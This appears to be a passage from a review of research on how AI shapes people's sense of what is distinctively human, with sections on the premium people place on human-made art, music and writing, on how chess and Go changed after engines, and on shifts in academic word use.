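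Kim and McGill explain both results with a general theory of judgment, the inclusion/exclusion model. When people judge a category, they may include an example they have just thought about, which shifts their judgment towards that example. If the example is too extreme to include, they use it as a standard of comparison instead. For instance, people rate themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. On this view, a dancing robot is similar enough to humans to affect people's idea of what humans are like, but a robot with X-ray vision is too different to include, so people compare humans with it instead.

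### One's own mind and everyone else's

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own agency and experience, and how unique each is to humans, before and after reading a language model's responses. Afterwards, participants rated their own agency and experience more highly but thought both were less unique to humans.

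According to pilyoung's summary of the paper, 133 people took part, and the responses were ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. The developmental psychologist who wrote the summary suggests that people may protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it directly with themselves. She may be right, but reading good answers may also have made people notice how much they think and feel. People's own answers can change when they are asked the same questions twice, too.

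The fall in uniqueness is easier to explain. If a machine appears to think, thinking seems less unique to humans. People can change this belief about machines without caring any less about thinking, just as knowing that dogs breathe doesn't make them value breathing less.

### Does one account cover contrast and assimilation?

Most of these findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Suppose that how human someone seems depends on how much of each human trait they appear to have, $h_j$, and how essential that trait is to being human, $w_j$:

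$$H = \sum_j w_j h_j$$

Santoro and Monin asked how essential each trait is, which is $w_j$. Kim and McGill measured the degree to which people seem human, which depends on both $w_j$ and $h_j$. Jacobs and colleagues asked participants about $h_j$ for their own minds, and separately about whether anything else has the trait. Xu and colleagues asked whether a trait is more essential for humans than for robots.

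The effects could cancel out. Suppose love has a weight of 8 and a stranger seems to have 0.9 of the full human capacity for it. Love then contributes 7.2 to how human the stranger seems. If reading about an emotionally skilled AI raised the weight to 9 but lowered the stranger's apparent capacity to 0.8, the contribution would still be 7.2, but the reader would consider love more essential to being human and other people less capable of it.

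The inclusion/exclusion model covers both assimilation and contrast in judgments of how human people seem. It may also help explain Santoro and Monin's result, if readers of an article about an "AI revolution" put AI in a separate category from themselves. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports a similar contrast in art: a painting labelled as human-made seems more creative after one labelled as AI-made. But the model doesn't explain why people would judge love to be more essential to being human. Explaining that requires something like the identity account, in which people want to remain distinct from AI.

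Xu and colleagues offer some evidence for that motive, but Kim and McGill's results did not change when they adjusted for how threatened people felt by the robot. Kim and McGill think their machines may not have looked human enough to be threatening, and that a more realistic robot could prompt people to defend their humanity. If so, assimilation might turn into contrast both when a machine is obviously alien and when it is disturbingly close to human.

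Surveys offer some further support for the idea that people see AI as a rival group. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, found in several samples, mostly Chinese, that people with more experience of AI identified more strongly with humanity. The link remained when they controlled for education, international mobility and perceived threats from AI. However, they scored identification with humanity relative to identification with Chinese people, so someone could score highly because they identified weakly with Chinese people. The surveys also can't show that using AI caused the stronger identification.

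A better test would vary both how emotional a machine seems and how alien its powers are, then ask the same people how essential each trait is to being human and how much of it other people have. If contrast raised both ratings and assimilation lowered both, the inclusion/exclusion model could plausibly explain all the results. If an emotional machine made other people seem colder but made warmth seem more essential, two processes would be involved.

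### Essential does not mean valuable

None of these experiments measured revaluation directly. People can consider a trait essential to being human without valuing it. For example, they may think envy is essential to being human and still wish there were less of it. Someone could also value logic more after reading about AI without considering it more essential to being human.

Monin expects employers to seek out interpersonal skills more as AI improves, but his experiments did not involve employers or wages. An experiment on job assessment suggests that AI can also make it more useful to display an ability that machines share with us. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2,370 people ranked attributes to present themselves to an assessor. They presented themselves as slightly more analytical when the assessor was an AI than when it was a human. But when the researchers asked people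 to think of reasons why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical to the AI than to a human. People emphasized the traits they thought would earn a good assessment, so the instrumental value of being analytical changed with their beliefs about the assessor.

Choices can differ from ratings as well. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates that people may think a machine's caring message is better and still want one from a person. Researchers who collected only ratings would have missed this preference, while those who collected only choices might have concluded that people thought the human messages were better written.

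It is also unclear how long the effects last. Participants read an article or watched a short video, then answered questions in the same session. Kim and McGill say only that brief exposure changed attitudes and behaviour at least temporarily. The effects might grow in people who use AI every day, or those people might get used to it, a possibility Santoro and Monin raise.

### Traits that people now see in AI

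Santoro and Monin's list of distinctive traits may no longer match what people think of AI. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that, among users from several cultures, 90% rated a chatbot they had talked to as at least somewhat intelligent, 78% said it was empathetic and 75% rated it as conscious.

People often rate AI much lower when they haven't just talked to it. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities, and considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking, but below everything except robots for experience.

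Part of the disagreement may come from the word "empathetic", which can describe a kind reply as well as a feeling. That does not explain why so many users called a chatbot conscious. Talking to a chatbot may make it seem more alive than seeing its name in a list does, and the way others describe it may also matter. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* found that people attributed more mental capacities to language models after watching a short video that presented them as companions. But Stone found no effect when a news story described ChatGPT in human or computational terms. Jacobs's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports that lonelier people tend to see more feeling in language models, depending on their previous exposure to them.

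Personality now looks the least secure of the ten distinctive traits. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which models told to adopt a particular human personality convinced judges they were people more than half the time. The conversations lasted five or fifteen minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. The judges could hardly use personality to tell the models from people, but they did not say that a machine has a personality, since they thought they were talking to a person.

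Morality is also becoming less clearly distinctive of humans. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as they did a chimpanzee. Happiness and love are probably more likely to remain distinctive, because people who call ChatGPT a good thinker still tend to deny that it feels much, though someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious might disagree.

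### Asking again as AI improves

Repeated surveys could show whether people's priorities change along with these beliefs, if they asked the same questions each year about which human abilities matter and, separately, which ones AI has. Forecasts of people's abilities can't replace these surveys because they don't measure what people value. In Imagining the Digital Future's 2025 survey, *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, 36% of experts expected more negative than positive change in people's ability to examine their own thinking, while 27% expected more positive than negative change. Someone who expects this ability to decline may value it more as a result.

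Repeating the experiment with the AI and tree articles would also help if researchers first asked each participant which of the twenty traits they think AI has. If the identity account is right, reading about AI will raise the importance of personality only among people who think AI lacks it. If it rises equally among people who think AI has a personality, they are not choosing traits to set themselves apart from machines.

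## Experiments that change who is said to have made a work

Someone who calls love essential to being human may not think more of a love poem because a person wrote it. Researchers can test this by changing the label on a work. They show everyone the same poem, picture or song, but tell some people, chosen at random, that a person made it and others that AI did. Because the work is identical, any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from what people believe about its maker. The human premium is then the average rating under the human label, $R_H$, minus the average under the AI label, $R_A$:

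$$P = R_H - R_A$$

A premium for human work may arise because people rate human work higher or because they rate AI work lower. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that people who knew the source of a piece of content favoured human work but showed no aversion to AI work.

### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports sixteen experiments with a total of 27,491 participants. The researchers preregistered all of them, recording their plans before collecting the data. In a typical experiment, people read a short piece by ChatGPT and were told that the writer was either an AI model or "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The supposed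 human writer was usually an anonymous amateur, so a famous name cannot explain the difference.

The researchers tried many ways to shrink the penalty. They wrote stories about animals, aliens and robots, had people read about AI's emotional abilities first, and gave the AI a name and a gender. Some apparent effects did not replicate. For example, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI human features made the penalty larger in one experiment but not in two repeats.

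Bad writing by ChatGPT does not explain the penalty either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Those who believed that an AI had written the story found it 0.39 points less appealing than those who believed a person had. The drop was the same for those who thought a person had written it with AI's help. This does not fit well with the idea that readers reward effort, since someone who writes with AI still does some of the work.

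Raj and colleagues think the penalty arises because AI writing seems inauthentic. They support this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a label into two parts:

$$c = c' + ab$$

Here $c$ is the label's total effect on ratings, $a$ is its effect on how authentic the writing seems, $b$ is how much ratings rise with each point of authenticity, and $c'$ is the part of the label's effect that authenticity doesn't explain. Suppose the AI label lowers authenticity by 0.8 points, and each point of authenticity goes with an appeal rating half a point higher. Authenticity then accounts for a 0.4-point drop in the rating. In every experiment where the researchers measured authenticity, the label had no significant negative effect after they controlled for authenticity.

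But the researchers randomly assigned the label, not how authentic the story felt, so a reader who dislikes a story because AI wrote it may then call it inauthentic. "Authentic" may also mean little more than "human-made", in which case the analysis restates the penalty instead of explaining it. In three experiments, the effort that readers thought had gone into the writing explained the penalty about as well as authenticity did, which fits the effort heuristic.

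The identity account gets less support. In two experiments, the researchers asked whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity, and the answers did not explain the penalty. Millet and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people, and one result seems to favour the account. According to *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the AI label made art seem less creative and less awe-inspiring, especially to people who believe that only humans can be creative. But people who are sure that machines can't create need not feel threatened by them. They may simply conclude that a picture made by a machine isn't creative.

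### Paintings judged side by side

Label experiments on pictures give similar results. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* describes an analysis that combined 191 effects from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. Believing that AI had made a picture generally made people enjoy it slightly less.

The size of the premium for human-made work seems to depend on whether people compare it with AI-made work. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, by Horton and colleagues, reports six experiments with 2,965 people that tested ratings with and without this comparison. In the first experiment, 119 people each rated 28 images, half of them randomly labelled as AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.45 points for how expensive the image seemed. More than 70% of the participants said they could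 not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

In the second experiment, each person saw only one kind of label or none. Images labelled as AI-made still seemed less skilful and less expensive than unlabelled ones, but the label no longer significantly affected how complex or colourful they looked. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) similarly reports a clear preference for human art when 102 people had to choose between two pictures, but separate ratings by 250 people did not reliably show it.

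Horton and colleagues then asked whether AI art changes how people see human art. They showed 405 people two paintings in a fixed order, with the second always labelled as human-made. People rated the second painting higher when the first was labelled as AI-made than when it was also labelled as human-made. Two further experiments, with 789 and 709 people, produced the contrast in creativity already described. The human label raised a painting's ratings in this way only when people had just seen a painting they thought a machine had made.

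People who have just given a painting a low rating for creativity may give the next one a higher number without admiring it more, so the experiment does not show that AI will teach people to appreciate human artists. To show a lasting change, the researchers would have needed to bring the participants back a week later and ask them about only human paintings.

Horton and colleagues suggest that artists who use AI should encourage people to compare their work with pictures made by AI alone, because the comparison makes the human contribution look larger. They also suggest keeping the markets for human and AI art separate to protect human artists' prices. These suggestions may conflict, because visitors to a gallery that never showed AI art couldn't make that comparison there.

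### Soundtracks and electronic music

The evidence for a general human premium is weaker in music, where several experiments have not found one. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) cites three studies, of string quartets, pop and classical music, in which the supposed composer made no consistent difference. Shank and colleagues found that listeners liked classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them, but found no such difference for electronic music. They suggested that electronic music already sounds like something a machine would make.

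Stammer and colleagues tested more genres using 76 tracks they made with two AI music generators, Suno and Stable Audio. They told one group of listeners that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that some pieces were by people and some by AI, and asked them to guess which. The study had 178 participants, who each rated 18 tracks. Average liking on a five-point scale was 3.18 in the "soundtrack" group, 2.88 in the "AI" group and 2.87 in the group asked to guess.

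The premium did not differ significantly between genres. This does not contradict Shank and colleagues, because the study included no classical music, only electronic, jazz, pop, rock, and soul or funk. With so few listeners, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. The word "soundtrack" may suggest quality as well as a human composer, since a film-maker must have thought the music good enough to use.

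When the researchers adjusted for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI, the premium shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that attitudes largely drove it. Their data do not fully support this, because they had assigned the labels at random and found no significant differences between the groups' personal characteristics. People who felt positively about AI liked the music more whichever label they saw, so attitudes did not explain why the soundtrack label helped. Plausible values for the adjusted premium ranged from slightly below zero to 0.43, so it could be larger than the original estimate.

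The choice of generator affected ratings more than the label did. Listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, about twice the original premium. So a listener who prefers human composers might still enjoy a good AI track more than a mediocre human one.

### Ratings and payment

None of these ratings required people to give up money or time. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 Americans to do so for a story. Everyone read about the author Jason Brown and then started reading a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. The story was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, and it broke off as he began replying to a student who had used AI for her fiction assignment.

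To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of work copying out text. They named the most they would give, and a computer then picked an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much got the ending and gave the amount the computer picked, not the amount they had offered. Under this rule, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them, because a lower offer can't reduce what they give but may lose them the ending at an amount they would gladly have given.

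The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. The amount of work they offered differed by 0.04 minutes, and their reading time by about 2%. The label made almost no difference to the offers even among the 36.6% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing.

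The gap between ratings and payment may be smaller than it seems. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. By that pattern, a 0.28 standard deviation fall in ratings should have lowered offers by only 1.3 cents. The study's margin of error was about two cents either way, so it could not distinguish that drop from no drop. The uncertainty is greater among the roughly 240 people who said they preferred human writing.

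The experiment does rule out a large premium for human authorship when people pay to finish this story. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, the AI label cut people's estimates of a painting's monetary value by 62%. A similar cut would have taken about 11 cents off the average offer for the story's ending. But Horton's participants did not have to buy anything, and they were pricing a painting to own, not the end of a story they had already begun. Readers' curiosity about what the professor would do may have outweighed any interest in who wrote the story. Abel and Johnson also point out that people made their offers privately, whereas a buyer in ordinary life may pay for human work partly so that others will notice.

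Raj and colleagues also asked 864 people whether they would give up ten cents to read another piece by the same kind of writer. The label had no significant effect on their answers. This adds little, because the label did not significantly lower ratings of appeal in that experiment either.

### Bidding for prints and mugs

Auctions test whether people will pay more to own something a person made. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) registered a laboratory experiment with real bids for pictures. They first tested the pictures online and kept only those whose makers people could not identify. The subtitle of their 2025 working paper on the experiment, *No silver lining*, describes "consumer indifference" between human and AI production. This agrees with Abel and Johnson's result and extends it to objects people can take home.

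*Valuing AI Art* (2026) sets out the team's plan for a larger follow-up test with members of the British public. Some people would bid on small art prints and others on mugs printed with haiku. Each bidder would have £12 to spend and would see ten items, either all labelled human-made or all labelled AI-generated. The highest of four bidders would win but pay only the second-highest bid. As in Abel and Johnson's experiment, this gives people a reason to bid what the item is worth to them.

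The researchers predicted lower bids for AI-generated prints and mugs, despite the earlier indifference. They planned for about 250 people in each of the four groups, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about 60 pence per item if bids varied as much as in the laboratory. In July 2026, Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) announced the resulting working paper, *A Silver Lining?*, without saying whether the AI-generated items had drawn higher or lower bids.

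Real sales also point to a large gap, though the AI and non-AI works being sold were different. CGTrader sells 3D models to architects, game designers and other professionals. Fortune (2026) reports that one in six models uploaded to the site was AI-generated, but that these models accounted for only 2.6% of sales and one of every ninety dollars spent between June 2025 and May 2026. The average AI sale therefore earned less than half as much as the average sale of other models. Buyers may have cared who made the models, but the AI ones may also have been worse or harder to edit. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to offer buyers the same model, labelled sometimes as AI-made and sometimes as human-made.

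### Favourites that people think are human

Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made a work. Chen and colleagues studied these guesses using an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten posted in late 2024. The test asked 11,123 people which of 50 pictures humans had made, and let them name their favourite at the end. AI had generated 26 of the pictures, and people guessed about 61% correctly on average.

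People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. To check that this did not simply come from some people guessing "human" more often, or some pictures looking more human to everyone, the researchers estimated

$$\text{JudgedHuman}_{ij} = \beta\,\text{Favourite}_{ij} + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

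Here $\alpha_i$ is how readily person $i$ says "human", $\gamma_j$ is how human picture $j$ looks to people in general, $\beta$ is the extra chance that people judge a picture to be human-made when it is their favourite, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The estimate of $\beta$ was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, and was positive for all 50 pictures.

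People who disliked AI art were only somewhat less likely to choose it. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% had an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. But the first group more often thought a person had made their AI-made favourite (80%, compared with 56% in the second group). So about 37% of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art had an AI-made favourite that they thought was human work.

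These people may have known what they valued. Someone who wants art to come from a person can be wrong about who made a particular picture, just as someone who wants a real Gauguin can admire a forgery. We would learn more from what they said when they found out. In studies that both Chen and colleagues and Stammer and colleagues cite, people lowered their ratings of pictures or music after learning that AI had made them, which looks like a change in belief.

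People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may decide that a person made it because it moved them. The test asked for a favourite only after all the guesses, so people could have chosen from the pictures they already thought were human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing "human". Yet the AI-written poems had higher average ratings, 5.30 against 4.18, so liking a poem was a poor guide to who had written it. Asking for the rating first also does not show whether liking influenced the guess or the reverse, because a reader may have formed a suspicion about the author before rating the poem.

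In the poetry experiment, participants who had to guess who wrote the poems rated those they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-written. Telling other participants that a named poet, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. The two figures are similar, but only the second comes from random assignment.

Unlabelled work is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how the premium changes over time. In tests by Horton and colleagues, people assumed that most of the pictures were human-made, regardless of who had made them. In Stammer's study, listeners who knew that any track might be AI-generated liked the music no more than listeners who knew that all of it was AI-generated. If people become more suspicious of unlabelled work, its ratings may fall even though they care as much as before about who made it.

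### Has the premium changed since 2022?

A label experiment measures a preference about origin at one point in time. Both groups already live in a world where machines write stories and paint, so the experiment can't show whether the preference was different before. As with handmade vases, people may have had the preference long before they had a chance to show it.

*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) came closer to studying change. It randomly assigned 470 Americans to see AI-made art credited to AI, the same art credited to a human artist, or no art. The AI label reduced people's appreciation of the art. But seeing AI art did not significantly change how much of a mind people thought AI had, how threatening they found AI, or what they thought of careers in the arts. The experiment had a good chance of detecting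 effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, but it could have missed smaller ones.

People who liked the AI-credited art more were also more willing to accept AI as an artist and less worried that AI threatens jobs and well-being. Malecki and colleagues suggest that enjoying AI art may change people's attitudes. It could equally be that people who already accept AI as an artist find its art easier to like.

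To find out whether the premium is changing, researchers would have to measure it at least twice:

$$\Delta P = (R_{H,2} - R_{A,2}) - (R_{H,1} - R_{A,1})$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later dates. The works, the wording of the labels and the rating questions would have to stay the same, and each round would need a fresh sample from the same population. Subtracting one premium from the other cancels changes that affect both labels equally, such as a picture going out of fashion. Researchers should also offer the works for sale, because ratings and payments might change differently.

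Such a study would need far more people than an ordinary label experiment. An ordinary experiment needs about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the drop in Abel and Johnson's ratings. Detecting that the premium had halved would need about 6,400 people over the two dates, because the change is half as big as the original premium and both measurements add uncertainty.

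No existing data show clearly that the premium has grown or shrunk since 2022. Raj and colleagues found a penalty throughout the period from March 2023 to June 2024. Their earliest results were weaker and less consistent than most of the later ones, but this may not mean the penalty grew, because they also switched to a newer version of ChatGPT and changed both the pieces people read and the questions about them. Horton and colleagues found a premium in both 2017 and 2023, but those studies also had different designs. Michigan Ross says it is an open question whether the penalty will last, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

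The two rounds of art auctions come closest to a repeated measurement. However, the team moved from a laboratory to a national online sample and chose new pictures, and either change could explain any difference in bids between 2024 and 2026. Sales records may eventually be more useful. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of an image marketplace that has allowed AI-generated images since December 2022 and requires sellers to label them. Researchers could follow the prices of labelled images from that date, but they would need to separate changes in buyers' preferences from improvements in the images.

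Even a clear trend would not show whether people's values had changed. A growing premium might mean that people had come to care more about human makers, or only that they had learned how little effort an AI picture takes. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking participants at each date what they believe about AI and why they prefer human work. Among people who told Abel and Johnson they would pay more for human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. If AI puts more writers out of work, the second group may offer more for human stories even if they care about writers no more than before.

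## What people did afterwards: records from chess, Go and writing

An experiment with AI labels measures what people prefer at the time. Chess and Go players, however, kept records long before machines could beat them, so researchers can compare how professionals played before and after AlphaGo and count how many people still play. It is harder to tell which changes the engines caused, because nobody randomly gave strong engines to some players and not others.

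### How many people play

People did not give up chess after Deep Blue. Chess.com, a popular site for playing online, reports its membership in *Chess Stats* and in the announcement *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026):

| Date | Registered members |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 million |
| 2014 | 10 million |
| December 2022 | 100 million |
| September 2025 | More than 225 million |
| Early 2026 | 250 million |

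Active players are a better measure than registered members. Someone who played one game in 2014 and never came back is still registered, so total membership could keep rising while fewer people played each year. According to Axios' *Chess is young and hip now*, Chess.com had 6.4 million active players in the United States on June 1, 2026, up from 4 million a year earlier. Some of the additional players may have switched from other sites or from clubs.

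These figures cannot isolate the effect of engines. The earliest is from 2010, thirteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so there are no figures from before the match to compare with. Many other things have brought people to chess since 1997. The internet lets them find an opponent at any hour, and Axios credits the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and livestreamers such as the chess master Levy Rozman.

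Engines may even have attracted players. Rozman lists a chess bot called Mittens among the things that kept the game in the news. Broadcasters can also show an engine's running estimate of who is winning. In *go lives*, an August 2026 interview with the American Go teacher Nate Morse, the writer Frank Lantz says this helps him follow chess as a casual observer. If the estimates make chess more fun to watch, engines could have increased participation even if they made skill at chess seem less impressive.

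Go could serve as a comparison for chess, because no program beat a top Go professional until 2016. Suppose chess-club membership in some country fell by 10% between 1990 and 2010, while Go-club membership fell by 4%. Chess engines might explain the extra six percentage points if membership of both kinds of club would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That assumption would fail if, for example, a popular television series drew people to only one of the games.

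The membership figures count against the simple prediction that people will lose interest in a game once the best players can no longer beat a machine. They also suggest that chess has become more fashionable since 1997, though that doesn't mean it has regained its reputation as the peak of intellectual activity. Rozman, who is 30, told Axios that being a chess player was "not the coolest thing in the world" when he was growing up. Now there are chess nights at bars, and younger Americans are more likely to play than older ones.

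The evidence on participation in Go is less clear. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, wrote that the game became even more popular in Korea after he played AlphaGo, but he gave no figures and was writing on the blog of Google, the company behind AlphaGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, sounded less satisfied with the state of the game. In 서울신문's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), an interview in a Seoul newspaper, he said one of his goals was to restore the Go world's vitality.

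The Korean government has also spent 30 billion won on Go over nine years, and 정 (2026), in *바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입…성과는 ‘깜깜이’*, reports that it is unclear what the money achieved. Lee and Shin could both be right if the match caused a burst of interest that later faded. But neither the subsidy nor a champion's wish for more support proves that Go declined, since a healthy game may have both.

### Whether engines flatten style

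More people may be playing chess but getting something different from it. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues surveyed 50 people for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), most of them connected with a university tournament in Bologna in September 2025. 92% said that players have identifiable styles, and 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made styles less diverse. Asked to imagine that chess had been "solved", meaning that the best move in every position was known, 70% agreed that style would lose its meaning. All 50 agreed that surprise and variability still matter when people play each other.

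The 70% figure comes from 50 volunteers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The question may also have influenced their answers, since the text before it described the concern that engines make everyone play alike.

One reason to doubt the majority's view of solved chess is that several moves in a position may lead to the same result with perfect play, and a person could still prefer the one that sets the opponent the hardest problems. Lantz makes a related point about poker, where perfect play wins less than it could against a drunk tourist because it does not exploit his mistakes. A chess player who knew every best move could still show a style in how she exploited human weaknesses. The unanimous answer about surprise suggests that the respondents partly agreed.

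The survey measured what players think has happened to style. For Go, there are enough recorded games to check.

### Two hundred patterns become twenty

Go players begin most games with standard patterns in the corners of the board, called joseki. Generations of professionals refined them until each seemed to leave both sides with equal chances. Nobody could measure those chances until strong programs could estimate the probability of winning after every move. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines what professionals did once they had such a program. It uses nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and compares those played before February 2017, when the program Leela became public, with those played afterwards.

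Professionals quickly stopped playing the corner patterns they had favoured. The pattern that became most common after Leela had almost never appeared before, yet it soon made up 18.7% of all the corner patterns they played. The four most common patterns in a given year accounted for 8–13% of the total before Leela and as much as 37% afterwards.

Choi and colleagues also used a measure of concentration that economists apply to markets. It adds up the squares of the patterns' shares:

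$$C = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of pattern $i$. If professionals used $n$ patterns equally often, $C$ would be $1/n$, so $1/C$ can be read as an effective number of patterns. $C$ rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so the effective number fell from about 200 to about 20.

The best players converged the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for players in the bottom tenth. The program recommends moves without explaining them, and Choi and colleagues think the best players understand its suggestions better. In 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), Lee similarly says AI has widened the gap in skill because top players make better use of it. Others think AI has narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings. Both could be true of different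 stages of the game, since weaker players can memorize openings more easily than they can learn to judge the positions that follow.

Professionals abandoned the old patterns, apparently because their beliefs changed. They wanted patterns that would not put them at a disadvantage, and they learned that some of the old ones did. A player could drop a pattern for this reason and still find it beautiful. Leading players earn more than $100,000 a year in prize money, so their choices in serious games are especially poor evidence of which patterns they like.

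### Better moves and newer ones

The evidence for flattening seems to conflict with another study of professional Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, to compare each move with the best one available. The less a move reduced the player's chance of winning, the higher it scored for quality. Adjusted for which players were active, quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

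The measure of novelty was the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the database. A game might follow an earlier one for nine moves and depart from it on the tenth. Until 2016 these departures came later and later, as one would expect when a database fills up with sequences. After AlphaGo, they suddenly began to come earlier.

Shin and colleagues then tested whether the new moves were good ones:

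$$Q = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 AN + \text{controls}$$

$Q$ is the quality of a move, $A$ is 1 if the move came after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is 1 if the move was the game's first departure from known sequences and 0 otherwise. The estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.60$, $\beta_2 = -0.61$ and $\beta_3 = 0.52$. Before AI, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.12, so the gap shrank to about 0.09.

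The researchers suggest that AI prompted players to break with tradition, which may have improved their play. Each game has only one novel move among the sixty the researchers examined, so most of the improvement must come from the other moves. Those moves may have improved partly because a player who is willing to leave a known sequence thinks more freely afterwards.

Professionals might simply have memorized the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

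- About 60% of the moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too.
- Nearly every game had left known sequences by move 21, so players could hardly have memorized what to do next, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players responded better than before even when an opponent had just departed from the machine's recommendations.

These results show that players learned more than a list of moves. They don't show that players came to understand the game as a machine does, because a player can memorize a general rule, such as when to play in a corner early, and apply it in positions she has never seen.

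A competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) disagrees with the main conclusion, arguing in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data suggest AI has had a minimal impact on human performance. With millions of moves, even a tiny improvement would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't answer the objection. The study also stops at move 60, and a professional game can last more than 200. On the other hand, the rise followed 66 years in which quality hardly changed, so something unusual seems to have happened in the opening.

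The findings that players became more original and that they converged on the same few patterns are compatible, because the two teams measured different things. Choi and colleagues looked at one corner at a time, while Shin and colleagues followed the order of moves over the whole board. Two games can use the same four corner patterns and still differ by the tenth move, because the players switch between corners at different moments.

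Morse's account fits this explanation. In his interview with Lantz, he says that AI taught people to break off a pattern early when something elsewhere on the board matters more. Players can then combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways. A simpler explanation is that when everyone adopted a new pattern in 2017, the first games to include it were novel by definition, even though the players were all copying the same machine.

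The evidence from Go gives some support to the chess players who said that AI flattens style, at least for play in the corners. But Choi and colleagues also found that professionals now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare with a program. Styles may survive there, but neither team measured how much individual players differ from one another late in the game.

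### Words that writers dropped

Go professionals openly adopted patterns common in machine play. Academic writers at first adopted words common in machine-generated text, often because a machine was doing the writing, but some later stopped using them.

Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They found that words such as "delves" suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. They compared the frequency of these words with the frequency expected from earlier trends, and estimated that writers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

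In early 2024, researchers and journalists drew attention to words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". Geng and Trotta report in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" and several similar words soon became less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints, while other favoured words, such as "significant", continued to spread. They suggest that authors had begun to choose among the model's outputs or edit them.

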